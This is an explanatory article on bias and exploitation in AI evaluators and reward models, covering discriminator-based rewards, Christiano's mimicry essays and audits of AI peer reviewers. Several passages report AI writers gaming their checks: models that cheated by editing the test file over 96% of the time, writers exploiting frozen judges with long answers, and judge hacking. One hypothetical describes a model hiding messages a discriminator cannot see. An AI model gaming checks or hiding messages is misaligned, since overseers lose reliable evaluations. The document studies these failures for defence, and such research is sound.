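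The "verifier" for stories was also Gemini, which passed any story it chose over a human-written one. This filter can't guarantee that the rejected stories are good, because if Gemini is biased toward machine prose, weak machine stories will pass more easily than they should.

Detecting who wrote an answer can sometimes expose a real flaw in it. In Countdown-Code, a version of the number puzzle, a writer can cheat by changing the file that tests its answer. Writers trained on the verifier's reward cheated more than 96% of the time, even when penalized for drifting from their starting point. Adding the discriminator cut cheating to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to treat it as a sign of the writer's work.

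An ideal discriminator would penalise cheating only while the writer cheated more often than the references did. The reference answers came from another model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. If 96% of the writer's passing answers cheated, a cheating answer would score $0.1/(0.1+0.96) = 0.09$. If only 1% did, it would score $0.1/(0.1+0.01) = 0.91$, although cheating would be just as wrong. The actual discriminator also trained on older answers, which would have kept some examples of cheating in its rejected class.

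### Rejecting texts that fool a reward model

A developer can also choose rejected texts that look better than they are. Bukharin and colleagues' method, Adv-RM, uses an attacking model to search for poor texts that a reward model scores highly, then trains the reward model to rank them lower.

The attack uses two reward models, the target $R_1$ and a second model $R_2$, with scores adjusted to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The attacker's reward for text $y$ is

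$$\begin{cases} R_1(y) - \lambda R_2(y) & \text{if } R_1(y) \text{ is above the average for ordinary answers,} \\ R_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $C$ is large enough to make any attack that fails to impress the target unprofitable. With $\lambda = 10$, a text that both models score at 1 earns $1 - 10 = -9$. A text that the target scores at 1 and the second model at −2 earns $1 + 20 = 21$. Reinforcement learning therefore leads the attacker to texts that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

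The researchers kept the attacks that the target reward model scored above average and that produced unusually strong disagreement. They paired each attack with an above-average answer from an ordinary model and labeled the attack as the rejected text. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, retrained the reward model from scratch, and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attacks no longer worked.

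Each of the three large public reward models attacked had a different weakness. One gave high scores to answers that repeated the question, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Human annotators compared about 50 attacks on each model with ordinary answers and confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of cases.

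A writer trained against the improved reward model kept improving on its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained against an ordinary reward model. Accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, was nearly the same (84.0% compared with 83.3%). Using many more than 1,000 attacks made the writer worse, perhaps because the attacks are so alike. The method also takes about three times as much computing time as ordinary training.

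Machines wrote both the rejected texts, which are probably poor, and the preferred ones, so the evaluator can't lower its loss by penalising machine prose in general. Training on these pairs wouldn't remove a penalty the evaluator already applies to machine prose either, because the penalty cancels out within each pair. The evaluator could learn to recognise the attacking model, but the habits that the attacks exposed, such as gibberish, would be flaws in anyone's writing.

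The quality labels depend on the second reward model. Bukharin and colleagues tested whether disagreement between the two models tracked answer quality, using a larger reward model's scores as a stand-in for true quality. Among ordinary answers, the correlation was close to zero (−0.05), while among the attacks, greater disagreement was strongly associated with lower quality (−0.70). But if both reward models overrate a text, the attacker isn't rewarded for finding it. If the second model underrates a harmless style, the attacker may produce that style and teach the target to underrate it too.

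### Labels based on how a text was made

Chu and colleagues want a judge that keeps improving without any human data. Their system has a Challenger that writes tasks, a Solver that answers them, and a Judge that scores the answers. The Challenger learns to write tasks on which the Solver scores poorly, and the Solver learns to raise its scores. The system labels the Judge's new training pairs by how each answer was produced, because using the Judge's own scores could reinforce its errors.

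In the first kind of pair, the Solver and the Challenger answer the same task, and the Solver's answer is always preferred because training rewards the Solver for good answers but the Challenger only for difficult tasks. In the second kind, the Challenger splits a task into smaller parts, the Solver answers each part, and the Challenger combines the results. This combined answer always ranks above the Solver's direct answer to the whole task. The Judge learns from both kinds of pair with the Bradley–Terry loss.

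The system beat the alternatives by an average of 4.2 points on eleven tests with checkable answers and 8.0 points on three without. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the other self-training systems started getting worse after two. Training the Judge alongside the other models also gave better results than freezing it. The labels must therefore be right often enough to be useful, at least for training a writer.

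The rejected class contains the Challenger's answers and the Solver's direct answers, whatever their quality. If the Challenger answers a task correctly and the Solver gets it wrong, the pair still trains the Judge to prefer the Solver's answer. On their own, pairs of Challenger and Solver answers can't separate quality from source, because the Challenger always wrote the rejected answer, so the Judge could lower its loss just by marking down the Challenger's style.

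The second kind of pair partly offsets this, because the Challenger puts together the preferred answer. If the two kinds are equally common, marking down the Challenger's style helps the Judge on the first kind and hurts it on the second, as with balanced pairs of human and machine work. The protection is incomplete because a combined answer may keep much of the Solver's wording. The Judge could also still learn other signs of how a text was made. For example, combined answers may tend to be longer, and a Judge could learn to reward length.

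Both models are machines, so these pairs don't directly train an evaluator in how to treat human work. The Writing Quality Reward Model learns from AI drafts and human experts' edits of them, and treats the edited version as better. The two versions share a topic and much of their wording, so they match more closely than a machine text and an unrelated human one.

But source and quality still change together, because the rejected text is always an unedited machine draft and the preferred text always includes a person's edits. If editors routinely delete a phrase that chatbots overuse, the evaluator can learn to penalize it wherever it appears, even in a proof. A developer could better separate source from quality by adding pairs in which an expert improved a human draft, a model improved a human draft, or a person's edits made a machine draft worse.

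## Evaluators that recognise the writer instead of judging the work

An evaluator trained to reject a model's outputs may learn to recognise the model instead of finding its mistakes. If the model could change its style at will, it would drop any habit that identified it, until only real flaws separated its work from the human references. But a model can't drop every habit, and the evaluator can reject its work for those that remain, however good the work is.

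### Hugh, Arthur and Eva

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, analysed this problem in several essays from around 2016. One of them, *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, describes a game in which a person, Hugh, performs a task such as writing a clear explanation. Arthur is a model that learns to imitate Hugh, and Eva is a model that guesses which of them did the work. In one version, Eva sees a piece of work from each. Eva gains a point for telling them apart and loses a point for mixing them up, and Arthur's score is the reverse. Arthur gets no other information about the task, so its training rewards only passing for Hugh.

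The scheme works well when the discriminator can tell human work from machine work by its quality. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives the example of a model that can't solve Sudoku puzzles. If people always solve them, the discriminator can check each solution and identify the model by its mistakes.

In *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, Christiano describes a developer who wants Arthur, an AI, to play a video game as well as possible without doing anything a person wouldn't. Hugh, the human player, sometimes collects a star, which Arthur cannot learn to do. Eva, the evaluator, may then learn that whoever collects a star is human. Because this rule becomes Arthur's reward, Arthur is trained to chase stars and may finish with very few points, even if it could have scored as many as Hugh.

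Suppose Hugh collects a star in 60% of his games, Arthur never does, and both score equally well. Eva can be right 80% of the time by guessing "Hugh" when there is a star and "Arthur" when there isn't. The score doesn't improve these guesses, so Arthur gets no reward for keeping it high. If Arthur's score falls, low scores become a clue that he was the player, and an ideal discriminator would start penalising them at once. The problem is therefore most serious when Eva learns slowly or can only learn simple rules.

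Even an ideal discriminator can reward failure. *Against mimicry* gives the hypothetical example of a person teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in about 3 seconds 95% of the time, and the pile collapses the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks too, but only in 6 seconds. The ideal discriminator scores each attempt by the probability that a person produced it. The person never takes 6 seconds, so a slow success scores 0. A collapse looks the same whoever causes it, so even if the robot's pile collapses every time, each collapse scores $0.05/(0.05+1) \approx 0.05$, which is more than a slow success.

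### Habits the writer cannot drop

The same thing can happen with prose. Suppose a writer model cannot avoid using a certain phrase, which appears in all of its works and in 2% of human works, and that human and machine works are equally often sound. If the evaluator judges by the phrase alone, any work containing it scores $0.02/(0.02+1) \approx 0.02$. The model cannot raise that score by improving its arguments, and a journal with a cut-off of 0.5 would reject everything the model wrote.

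The clearest measurements of this failure come from robotics. *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019) trained a discriminator to tell whether images showed a simulated robot arm controlled by a human or by a learning agent, and used the discriminator's score as the agent's reward. On one task, lifting a red block, the agent did well until the researchers added two irrelevant blocks. The discriminator had memorised where the blocks started in the 100 human demonstrations, so any other arrangement identified the agent. The agent could not change those starting positions, however skilfully it lifted the red block.

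Żołna and colleagues also explain why this gets worse as training continues. At first the agent is clumsy, and the discriminator can identify it by its mistakes. As the agent improves, it makes fewer telling mistakes, and the discriminator has to rely more on irrelevant details. As models made fewer errors, an evaluator of writing would face the same problem.

When an evaluator recognises the writer, its reward no longer guides the writer's learning. Żołna and colleagues tested an extreme case, a reward of 1 for every human image and 0 for every image from the agent. Agents trained on it earned about half as much on the lifting task as those trained with the researchers' own method, and they failed to learn when the extra blocks were present. *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation* (2026) describes a similar problem in language models that learn by imitating a stronger "teacher"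 model. A critic can reliably tell the teacher's answers from the student's without separating the student's better answers from its worse ones. The student's answers then all get similar scores, and the small differences between them may be mostly noise.

The evaluator also penalises people who share the writer's habit. In the example, the 2% of human works that contain the phrase get the same score of 0.02. Authors who have a chatbot correct their English would be at particular risk. Żołna and colleagues' discriminator made this kind of mistake on 25 human demonstrations that it had not trained on. It classified them as the agent's work, although it scored the human demonstrations in its training data close to 1.

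An evaluator can become too lenient when a new writer replaces the old one. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that a discriminator's reward depends on which model outputs served as its rejected examples. If an evaluator relied on a telltale phrase to reject the old model's work, it will accept nearly all the work, sound or not, of a new model that makes the same errors without using the phrase.

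Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, tested a milder change, in which the writer was the same model throughout but kept learning. They trained small student models to imitate GPT-5-Chat, using a discriminator's score as the reward. When they froze the discriminator, the student began to exploit it after about 300 training steps by writing very long answers, up to 1,300 tokens. When they kept training the discriminator alongside the student, this exploitation didn't appear over thousands of steps. Retraining may therefore keep an evaluator from becoming too lenient with a new writer, but if it is trained to reject that writer's work, it may learn the writer's habits instead.

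### Meeting the machine halfway

Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to try to make Eva think he is Arthur while still succeeding at the task. In the video game, he would learn that collecting stars gives him away, either by watching Eva's guesses or by inspecting the classifier, and he would stop collecting them. Eva then trains again and may find another difference, which Hugh also removes if he can. Because Hugh always keeps his good score, Arthur must also score well to be mistaken for him.

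A journal could apply this by asking its reference authors to write sound papers in chatbot prose. Once the human and machine papers have the same mix of styles, an ideal discriminator can tell them apart only by finding flaws.

*Mimicry and meeting halfway* calls what the pair can achieve in this way their "intersection". Suppose training has ended and Arthur still can't do the task. Hugh always does it, and Christiano assumes that Eva can tell success from failure, so Eva can tell the two players apart. Eva's classifier then divides $W$, the set of all ways to do the task, into ways that look like Hugh's ($H$) and ways that look like Arthur's ($A$):

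$$W = H \cup A, \qquad H \cap A = \varnothing.$$

Training is stuck if Eva can learn to divide the methods for doing the task into two sets, $H$ and $A$, such that Hugh can't learn to succeed by any method in $A$ and Arthur can't learn to succeed by any method in $H$. If Eva can't learn such a division, the intersection of Hugh and Arthur can do the task.

This can exclude tasks that both players can do. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, both can move, but they have no way of moving in common. Similarly, suppose a mathematician can prove a theorem only with a short general argument, and a model can prove it only by checking 900 cases. Both proofs are valid, and an equally strict evaluator should accept both, but Eva can always tell them apart.

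The remedy also depends on Hugh understanding what gives him away. Christiano suggests giving him detailed feedback, a classifier he can inspect, or explanations of Eva's guesses. Hugh may also need AI tools to imitate Arthur convincingly. For example, an author could have a chatbot rewrite a paper, but the rewrite might change the argument.

It also doesn't help with flaws that Eva can't detect. *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* describes a hypothetical model that hides messages in cat drawings. A discriminator that can't see the messages can't tell these drawings from a person's, so training doesn't discourage the messages. Similarly, if an evaluator missed a kind of logical error, training wouldn't discourage the writer from making it.

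The main drawback is the labour involved. Hugh may have to redo his work each time Eva finds a new cue, and again when a new writer arrives. Christiano acknowledges this and proposes involving a person in only a few decisions, chosen at random or because another system flags a possible error. His essay includes no experiments. The game is also a method for training Arthur, and if it succeeds completely, Eva can do no better than guess. A journal that wanted to use Eva as an evaluator would still need a way to keep her useful.

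Żołna and colleagues found a remedy that requires less work from people. They collected human and agent images that differed only in irrelevant details, such as the first 10 frames of each attempt, before either the human or the agent had made progress on the task. Whenever the discriminator correctly classified at least half of these images, they reversed its training objective on them, so that it unlearned the cues it was using. On the task with extra blocks, this raised the agent's reward from about 30 to about 180 out of a possible 200. They report that gradient reversal, which trains an encoder so that an adversary can't identify the source, had not solved the problem in their setting.

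Suitable examples would be harder to find in writing, because the same sentences convey both the style and the argument. A journal might try acknowledgements or routine descriptions of equipment, which reveal little about whether a paper's main claim is sound.

### Sound and unsound work from both sources

A more direct solution is to label each training text by its soundness and include equal numbers of sound human, unsound human, sound machine and unsound machine works. Half the works from each source are then sound, so the source alone doesn't help predict the label. Style alone doesn't help either, if it is unrelated to soundness within each source. For example, if 90% of human works and 20% of machine works are plainly written, whether sound or not, then half of the plain works are sound and so are half of the polished ones.

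Bayes' rule shows what the balancing achieves. For a work with source $S$ and evidence $E$, such as the flaws that the evaluator finds, the odds that it is sound are

$$\frac{P(Y=1 \mid E,S)}{P(Y=0 \mid E,S)} = \frac{P(Y=1 \mid S)}{P(Y=0 \mid S)} \times \frac{P(E \mid Y=1,S)}{P(E \mid Y=0,S)}.$$

Balancing sets the first fraction on the right to 1 for both sources. The last fraction can still depend on the source if human and machine works tend to have different flaws.

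Suppose the training set has 100 sound and 100 unsound works by humans, and the same numbers by machines. Of the unsound human works, 80 contain a faulty assumption and 20 cite a paper that doesn't exist. Of the unsound machine works, 20 contain a faulty assumption and 80 cite a paper that doesn't exist. The evaluator catches every false citation but no faulty assumptions. It therefore finds no flaw in 180 human works, of which 100 (56%) are sound, and in 120 machine works, of which 100 (83%) are sound. Among these works, knowing whether a human or a machine wrote the work helps predict whether it is sound, so the evaluator can lower its loss by scoring human works lower. If flaws in machine works were harder to detect, it would learn to score machine works lower instead.

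Developers can prevent this by matching the kinds of flaw as well as the numbers, for example by inserting the same errors into sound works from both sources. But inserted errors may not resemble the ones people and models actually make, so an evaluator that learns to detect them may miss the real ones.

Balancing also discards data. The journal's 400 manuscripts include only 60 sound machine works, so a set with equal numbers of each of the four kinds can contain at most 240 manuscripts. The journal could keep all 400 by giving more weight to the rarer kinds, but the evaluator would then depend heavily on a few examples.

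An evaluator trained on balanced data will also give misleading probabilities when the real submissions aren't balanced. If it gives one of the journal's manuscripts a 90% chance of being sound, the actual probability is 93% if a human wrote it and 79% if a machine did, because a smaller share of the machine submissions are sound. The journal can tell its readers this without changing the cut-off for either source.

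### Correct model answers and corrupted human ones

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, come close to this design. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. Their method, R-AIRL, learns from expert solutions to score step-by-step solutions, then uses the scores to train a model to write them. They warn that treating every expert solution as good and every model solution as bad makes the evaluator more likely to learn style.

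The good examples include the expert solutions and any model solutions that reach the same final answer as the expert. The bad examples are model solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions that the researchers corrupted. For GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with human-written solutions, they changed plus signs to minus signs, altered numbers, or swapped the final answer with an earlier number. For medical and general science questions, they had a ChatGPT model write plausible reasoning that led to a wrong answer.

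They tested these choices on GSM8K with a 3-billion-parameter model. The second column below shows how often the evaluator scores a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one, where guessing gives 50%.

| Training examples | Correct solution scores higher | Accuracy of the trained writer |
|---|---|---|
| No check of model answers | 62% | 31% |
| Model answers that match the expert's count as good | 77% | 56% |
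| With altered numbers | 78% | 58% |
| With swapped numbers | 84% | 56% |
| With changed signs | 85% | 56% |

Counting correct model solutions as good made the largest difference. The corruptions made the evaluator better at ranking solutions but hardly changed the writer's accuracy. With the full set of corruptions, the correlation between the evaluator's scores and the solutions' format fell from 0.28 to 0.11. The correlation with correctness reached 0.54, up from 0.18 without the answer check. This is direct evidence that changing the training examples can make an evaluator rely less on surface features, though it comes from one small model on school maths.

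Another test rules out source recognition more clearly. Fanconi and colleagues took correct solutions from a single model, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for where the evaluator's score dropped most. With an evaluator based on Llama 3.1 8B, the largest drop came within one token of the error 65.8% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. Recognising the writer could not have helped the evaluator locate the errors, because all the solutions came from the same model.

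However, the method doesn't fully balance the sources. The share of model solutions that count as good depends on how often the model is right. If the model gets 80% of its answers right, the evaluator can gain by favouring its style. The flaws also differ, since the expert solutions contain planted slips while the model solutions contain the model's own mistakes. The experiments didn't compare the evaluator's error rates on human and machine solutions.

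R-AIRL needs questions whose final answers it can compare, though it doesn't need a person or program to mark each solution. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning, and the method will count that solution as good. R-AIRL takes more computing than simple imitation of the experts, but it beat imitation in seven of nine comparisons. A research paper rarely has a final answer to match, so a journal would need some other way to decide which papers are sound.

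### Rewarding sound criticism

*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator to find problems that threaten a paper's main claims. Many reviewer models are trained to write reviews that resemble human ones, so they may also copy human reviewers' dislike of a style. PaperCritic's evaluator is instead rewarded for criticisms that are correct and important.

Ryu and colleagues collected 23,215 criticisms of 989 ICLR submissions from 2020 to 2023. People wrote 62.4% of the criticisms and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 judged whether each criticism was sound (its premises were correct) and substantive (it raised at least a moderate concern about a main claim). Three experts also judged 226 of the criticisms. GPT-5.4's judgments correlated with theirs at 0.62, slightly higher than the experts' average correlation with one another (0.60).

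PaperCritic first imitates the criticisms that met both standards and then trains by reinforcement learning. Its reward combines precision $P$, the share of its own criticisms that are sound and substantive, with recall $R$, the share of the known good criticisms that it finds:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

If a reviewer makes eight criticisms, four of them good, and finds three of ten known problems, then precision is $P = 0.5$, recall is $R = 0.3$ and the reward is 0.375. The reviewer can't earn a high reward by listing every possible complaint, because precision would fall, or by making one safe criticism, because recall would be low.

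The 4-billion-parameter version of PaperCritic scored 45.1 out of 100 on new papers, compared with 23.7 for the best model of the same size trained with an earlier method. Claude Opus 5 scored 39.1 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 39.3, although PaperCritic's lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance. When Ryu and colleagues removed the reward for soundness, the precision of PaperCritic's criticisms fell from 47.4% to 13.1%.

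This reward doesn't favour rejecting machine-written papers, but Ryu and colleagues didn't test how PaperCritic treats them. Authors submitted the training papers before ChatGPT's release, so nearly all the text is human-written. PaperCritic also produces criticisms rather than decisions, so a journal would have to decide how many serious problems justify rejection.

The labels on the criticisms are also unevenly split by source. GPT-5.2 wrote 72.8% of the criticisms that met both standards, and people wrote 81.1% of the unsound ones. About 52% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met both standards, compared with 12% of the human ones, so a reward model could learn to favour GPT-5.2's style. The gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since human reviewers have less time to check every detail. But the scientists who rated reviews of *Nature*-family papers found a gap of only about 12 percentage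 points between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewers. The papers and standards differed, so this comparison doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 was lenient toward a model from its own family.

PaperCritic's prose also changed during reinforcement learning. The share of its criticisms containing the phrase "can you" rose from zero to 71.9%, and criticisms with the phrase were judged sound 15.5 percentage points more often than those without it. A request for evidence may be safer than an assertion because it makes fewer claims that could be wrong. The reward model may also have come to reward the phrase itself. Ryu and colleagues leave the cause to future work.

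A developer could balance the labels by using equal numbers of good and unsound criticisms from each source. Only about 1,700 of the human criticisms are good, so the balanced set would contain about 6,800 of the 16,700 good or unsound criticisms. That would stop the source from predicting the label, but it wouldn't correct any labels that GPT-5.4 got wrong. To correct those, experts would have to check more of the criticisms without knowing who wrote them.

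## Testing a trained evaluator

However developers train an evaluator, they need to audit it on works outside its training data to find out whether it is equally strict with human and machine work. The most direct way is to plant errors in sound works and see which of the altered works the evaluator accepts.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general problems such as contradictions, and each kind came in subtle, clear and blatant versions. A subtle mathematical error flips the sign of a minor term, while a blatant one gives an equation impossible units. The best systems found 71% of the errors in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning. The study didn't compare human-written and machine-written papers, but its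 method could easily be extended to do so.

### Building the test

The journal from the earlier examples would start by collecting sound works by people and by machines on similar topics, all newer than the evaluator's training data. Reading a paper is not enough to confirm that it is sound. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) cites a test of automated research in which four of seven manuscripts contained incorrect or invented numbers. Luo and colleagues found that audits of machine papers are much more accurate with the code and logs than with the paper alone. The journal should therefore check the code and data behind every work, whoever wrote it.

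The journal then makes a copy of each work and plants one error in it, using the same mix of error types and severities for human and machine-written work. As *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out, an evaluator can't find planted errors by searching online. But the edit may leave traces, especially if a model made it, so the original should get a harmless edit of about the same length.

The errors also need to vary in difficulty. If the evaluator catches all or none of them, its false acceptance rates for human and machine-written work will match even if it is biased. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. Models caught his first set so easily that he had to make harder ones, partly by deleting important information. The systems he then tested caught between 30 and 71 errors, and the seven errors that every system missed were all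 deletions.

Litvak didn't measure false alarms, and the systems that caught more errors generally raised more objections overall. The audit also needs the sound versions because an evaluator that objects to everything would catch every error.

Next, the journal removes names, filenames and acknowledgements. It must also remove statements about AI use. ICLR requires such a statement in every submission from 2027. Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, changed only this statement in 150 submissions. All six AI reviewers gave lower average ratings when the statement said that AI had done all the work, but none changed its ratings significantly when it said that AI had helped with writing or code.

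The journal can restore the labels later and swap them in a separate test. It should also repeat some evaluations with nothing changed, as Leysen and colleagues did, to measure random variation. They simulated a conference in which one accepted paper at a time disclosed that an AI agent had done much of the research. Among reviewers with a statistically significant penalty, 8 to 18 percentage points more of the accepted papers were rejected with this disclosure than when reviewed again unchanged. Reading the evaluator's explanations can't replace such a test. In *Value Leakage* (2026), model names biased the graders, but none of the 1,500 grading texts checked mentioned this.

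Finally, the evaluator reads all four groups: sound and flawed human works, and sound and flawed machine works. The journal records each verdict and whether the evaluator identified the planted error, because a flawed machine paper might be rejected for its style without the flaw being detected. An evaluator can also detect an error but not report it. Fang and colleagues traced some of ProReviewer's misses to errors it had noted in its working log but left out of its final review.

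### Interpreting the error rates

Suppose a test set contains 200 sound and 200 flawed works from each source. The evaluator accepts 180 sound works from each source, 20 flawed human works and 40 flawed machine works. Its false rejection rate is 10% for both sources, but its false acceptance rate is 10% for human work and 20% for machine work. It seems to miss more flaws in machine writing. If it instead accepted 190 of the sound machine works, it would more likely be applying a lower standard to machine work in general.

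The journal should repeat the audit with writers that were absent from training. If the evaluator rejects 30% of the training writer's sound works but only 10% of sound works by people and other models, it has probably learned the training writer's habits. If it correctly rejects the training writer's flawed works but accepts the same flaws from a new model, that would suggest its correct rejections relied on those habits.

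Works of mixed authorship help separate style from argument. A model can polish a human draft and its flawed copy, as long as someone checks that the error is still there and that the model didn't add another. If the evaluator accepts more of the flawed copies after polishing, the new prose is affecting its judgment. The journal can also have people edit machine drafts and record who supplied the argument and who wrote the sentences.

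| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More false acceptances and fewer false rejections for machine work | A lower standard for machine work |
| More false acceptances for machine work, with equal false rejections | Flaws that are harder for the evaluator to see in machine work |
| More false rejections for the training writer than for new writers | Recognition of the training writer |
| Different verdicts on the same argument after polishing | A response to style |
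| A gap that appears only when labels are visible | A response to the stated author |

### How many works the audit needs

A small audit can easily miss a large bias. Let $p_h$ and $p_m$ be the true false acceptance rates for human and machine work. The number of unsound works needed from each source is approximately

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_h(1-p_h)+p_m(1-p_m)\big]}{(p_m-p_h)^2}.$$

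The value 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. For rates of 10% and 20%,

$$n \approx \frac{7.84 \times (0.09+0.16)}{0.01} = 196,$$

or about 200 unsound works per source. Detecting a gap between 10% and 15% would take nearly 700.

With only 50 unsound works per source, the 95% interval around the measured gap is

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.09}{50}+\frac{0.16}{50}} \approx \pm\,0.14.$$

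If the evaluator accepts 5 of 50 flawed human works and 10 of 50 flawed machine works, the measured gap is 10 percentage points, but the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −4 to 24 points. The evaluator could therefore be slightly stricter toward machine work than human work, or far more lenient. An audit of this size would detect a real gap of 10 points less than a third of the time.

Failing to find a gap doesn't show that the evaluator is equally strict. Even if it accepted 20 of 200 flawed works from each source, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 6 percentage points either way. The journal should decide beforehand how large a gap it can tolerate, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

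Making several flawed copies of each work saves effort, but each copy provides less information than one made from a new work, because an evaluator that misses one error in a paper may be more likely to miss another. If the journal makes four flawed copies of each work and the correlation between their results is 0.2, it needs $1 + 3 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ times as many copies as it would with one copy per work, or 320 copies made from 80 works per source. Zubeldia and colleagues allowed for this correlation by resampling whole papers instead of individual errors when they calculated their intervals.

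Dividing the results by type of error also reduces precision. If the 200 flawed works include 50 of each of four types, the interval for each type is again about 14 points either way. More comparisons produce more false alarms, so Leysen and colleagues used a stricter standard for each result when they tested many reviewers and statements.

### Correct rankings can hide a shift in scores

Developers often test evaluators by showing them a better and a worse answer and counting how often the better one scores higher. This test can miss source bias entirely if both answers in each pair come from the same source, because a bonus for machine prose then applies to both answers or to neither.

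In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave eight evaluators the same pairs of answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. The evaluators generally gave higher scores to answers in languages with less training data. Many chose the better answer over 90% of the time, but with a single cut-off score for all languages, acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points.

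One reward model ranked 93% of English safety pairs and 87% of Ukrainian pairs correctly, but it scored 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones above the cut-off for acceptance. For a question about why free speech leads to hate speech, the model scored an answer that challenged the premise higher than one that agreed with it in both languages. But the answer that agreed with the premise scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off, and 3.57 in Ukrainian, above it.

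An audit for authorship bias should report error rates at the cut-off the journal uses. It can also test the evaluator on pairs with one work from each source, such as a sound human work and a flawed machine work, and then the reverse. If the evaluator does much better on one kind of pair, it may be favouring one source.

Adjusting the scores for each language removed 60.9% of the gap in acceptance rates on average. This requires identifying the language, and software can misidentify mixed-language text. Adjusting scores by source would require identifying whether a human or a machine wrote the text, which is far less reliable than telling English from Ukrainian.

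### After a writer trains against the evaluator

An evaluator can pass the audit and later fail it without any change to its weights. If developers use its verdicts to train a writing model, the model may learn to make errors that the evaluator misses. The evaluator's false acceptance rate would then rise for that model's work but not necessarily for human work.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured such a rise on school maths problems. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote answers and learned from its own judgments of them. Zhou checked the answers against a key that was not used in training. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. The false acceptance rate rose from 65.1% to 90.6%. It also rose when Zhou kept the original judge fixed, so the answers had become more convincing to that judge.

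Zhou deliberately limited the model's reasoning to keep its accuracy low. If $A$ is the share of answers that are correct, then

$$\text{acceptance rate} - A = (1-A)\,\text{FAR} - A\,\text{FRR} \leq 1-A.$$

When the writer was 20% accurate, the judge could overestimate its success by up to 80 points. When the writer could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the judge could overestimate its success by at most 16 points, and did so by about 9.

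Using more judges didn't solve the problem. Zhou tested a panel of judges from three companies' model families, which accepted an answer only if all three judges did. The panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before the writer was trained and 55% afterwards. Telling the judge to recompute the answer didn't help much either, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample of 128 problems.

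This rate fell to 1.2% when the judge had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the writer's. The judge could still see the writer's answer. If it nevertheless works independently and accepts only exact matches, it can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Its false acceptance rate therefore can't exceed its error rate on those problems, which was about 7% here.

Committing to an answer first works only if the judge can solve the problem and someone can compare the answers exactly. On programming problems, it made a weak judge easier to fool. A research paper rarely has one answer to match, although an evaluator could recalculate a statistic and commit to the result before seeing the paper's figure. Zhou leaves more open-ended work to future research.

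In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tested whether better judges are harder to fool. Wang trained small writer models on school maths problems against fixed judges, in 12 combinations. At the start, Wang set each judge's cut-off so that the judge accepted 80% of correct answers. The table shows results for the smaller writer, which has half a billion parameters. The second column gives the chance that the judge scores a correct answer above a wrong one.

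| Judge | Correct answer scores higher | False acceptance, before training | False acceptance, late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89% | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 84% | 27% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84% | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 83% | 27% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 74% | 45% | 99% |

Judges that were better at telling correct from wrong answers were generally fooled less, with a correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). Larger judges also did better than smaller ones from the same family, but judges of similar size from different families varied widely. Wang couldn't separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of how much more able it was than the writer. These judges were small and answered without reasoning, so current evaluators may be harder to fool.

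The journal should therefore repeat the audit after each round of writer training, with test works that neither model has trained on. The writer may have learned to make new kinds of errors, so besides planting the old kinds in its new work, the journal needs to find the writer's own errors with an independent check, such as an answer key or a rerun of the experiment.

### What bias-bounded evaluation guarantees

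Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026), in *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, offer a mathematical limit on how much an irrelevant change can affect scores. Let $D$ be a fixed batch of works and $D'$ the same batch after a random change to one work that leaves its relevant content intact, such as new formatting. If $M$ gives the adjusted scores for a batch, the guarantee is

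$$\Pr\big[\lVert M(D)-M(D')\rVert > \tau\big] \leq \delta.$$

Here $\tau$ is the largest acceptable shift in the scores and $\delta$ is the chance of exceeding it. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the scores shift by more than half a point at most 1% of the time.

The method measures the typical shift $\Delta$, pulls all the scores toward a central value if $\Delta$ is too large, and adds random noise. The guarantee requires

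$$\Delta\sqrt{2/\delta} < \tau.$$

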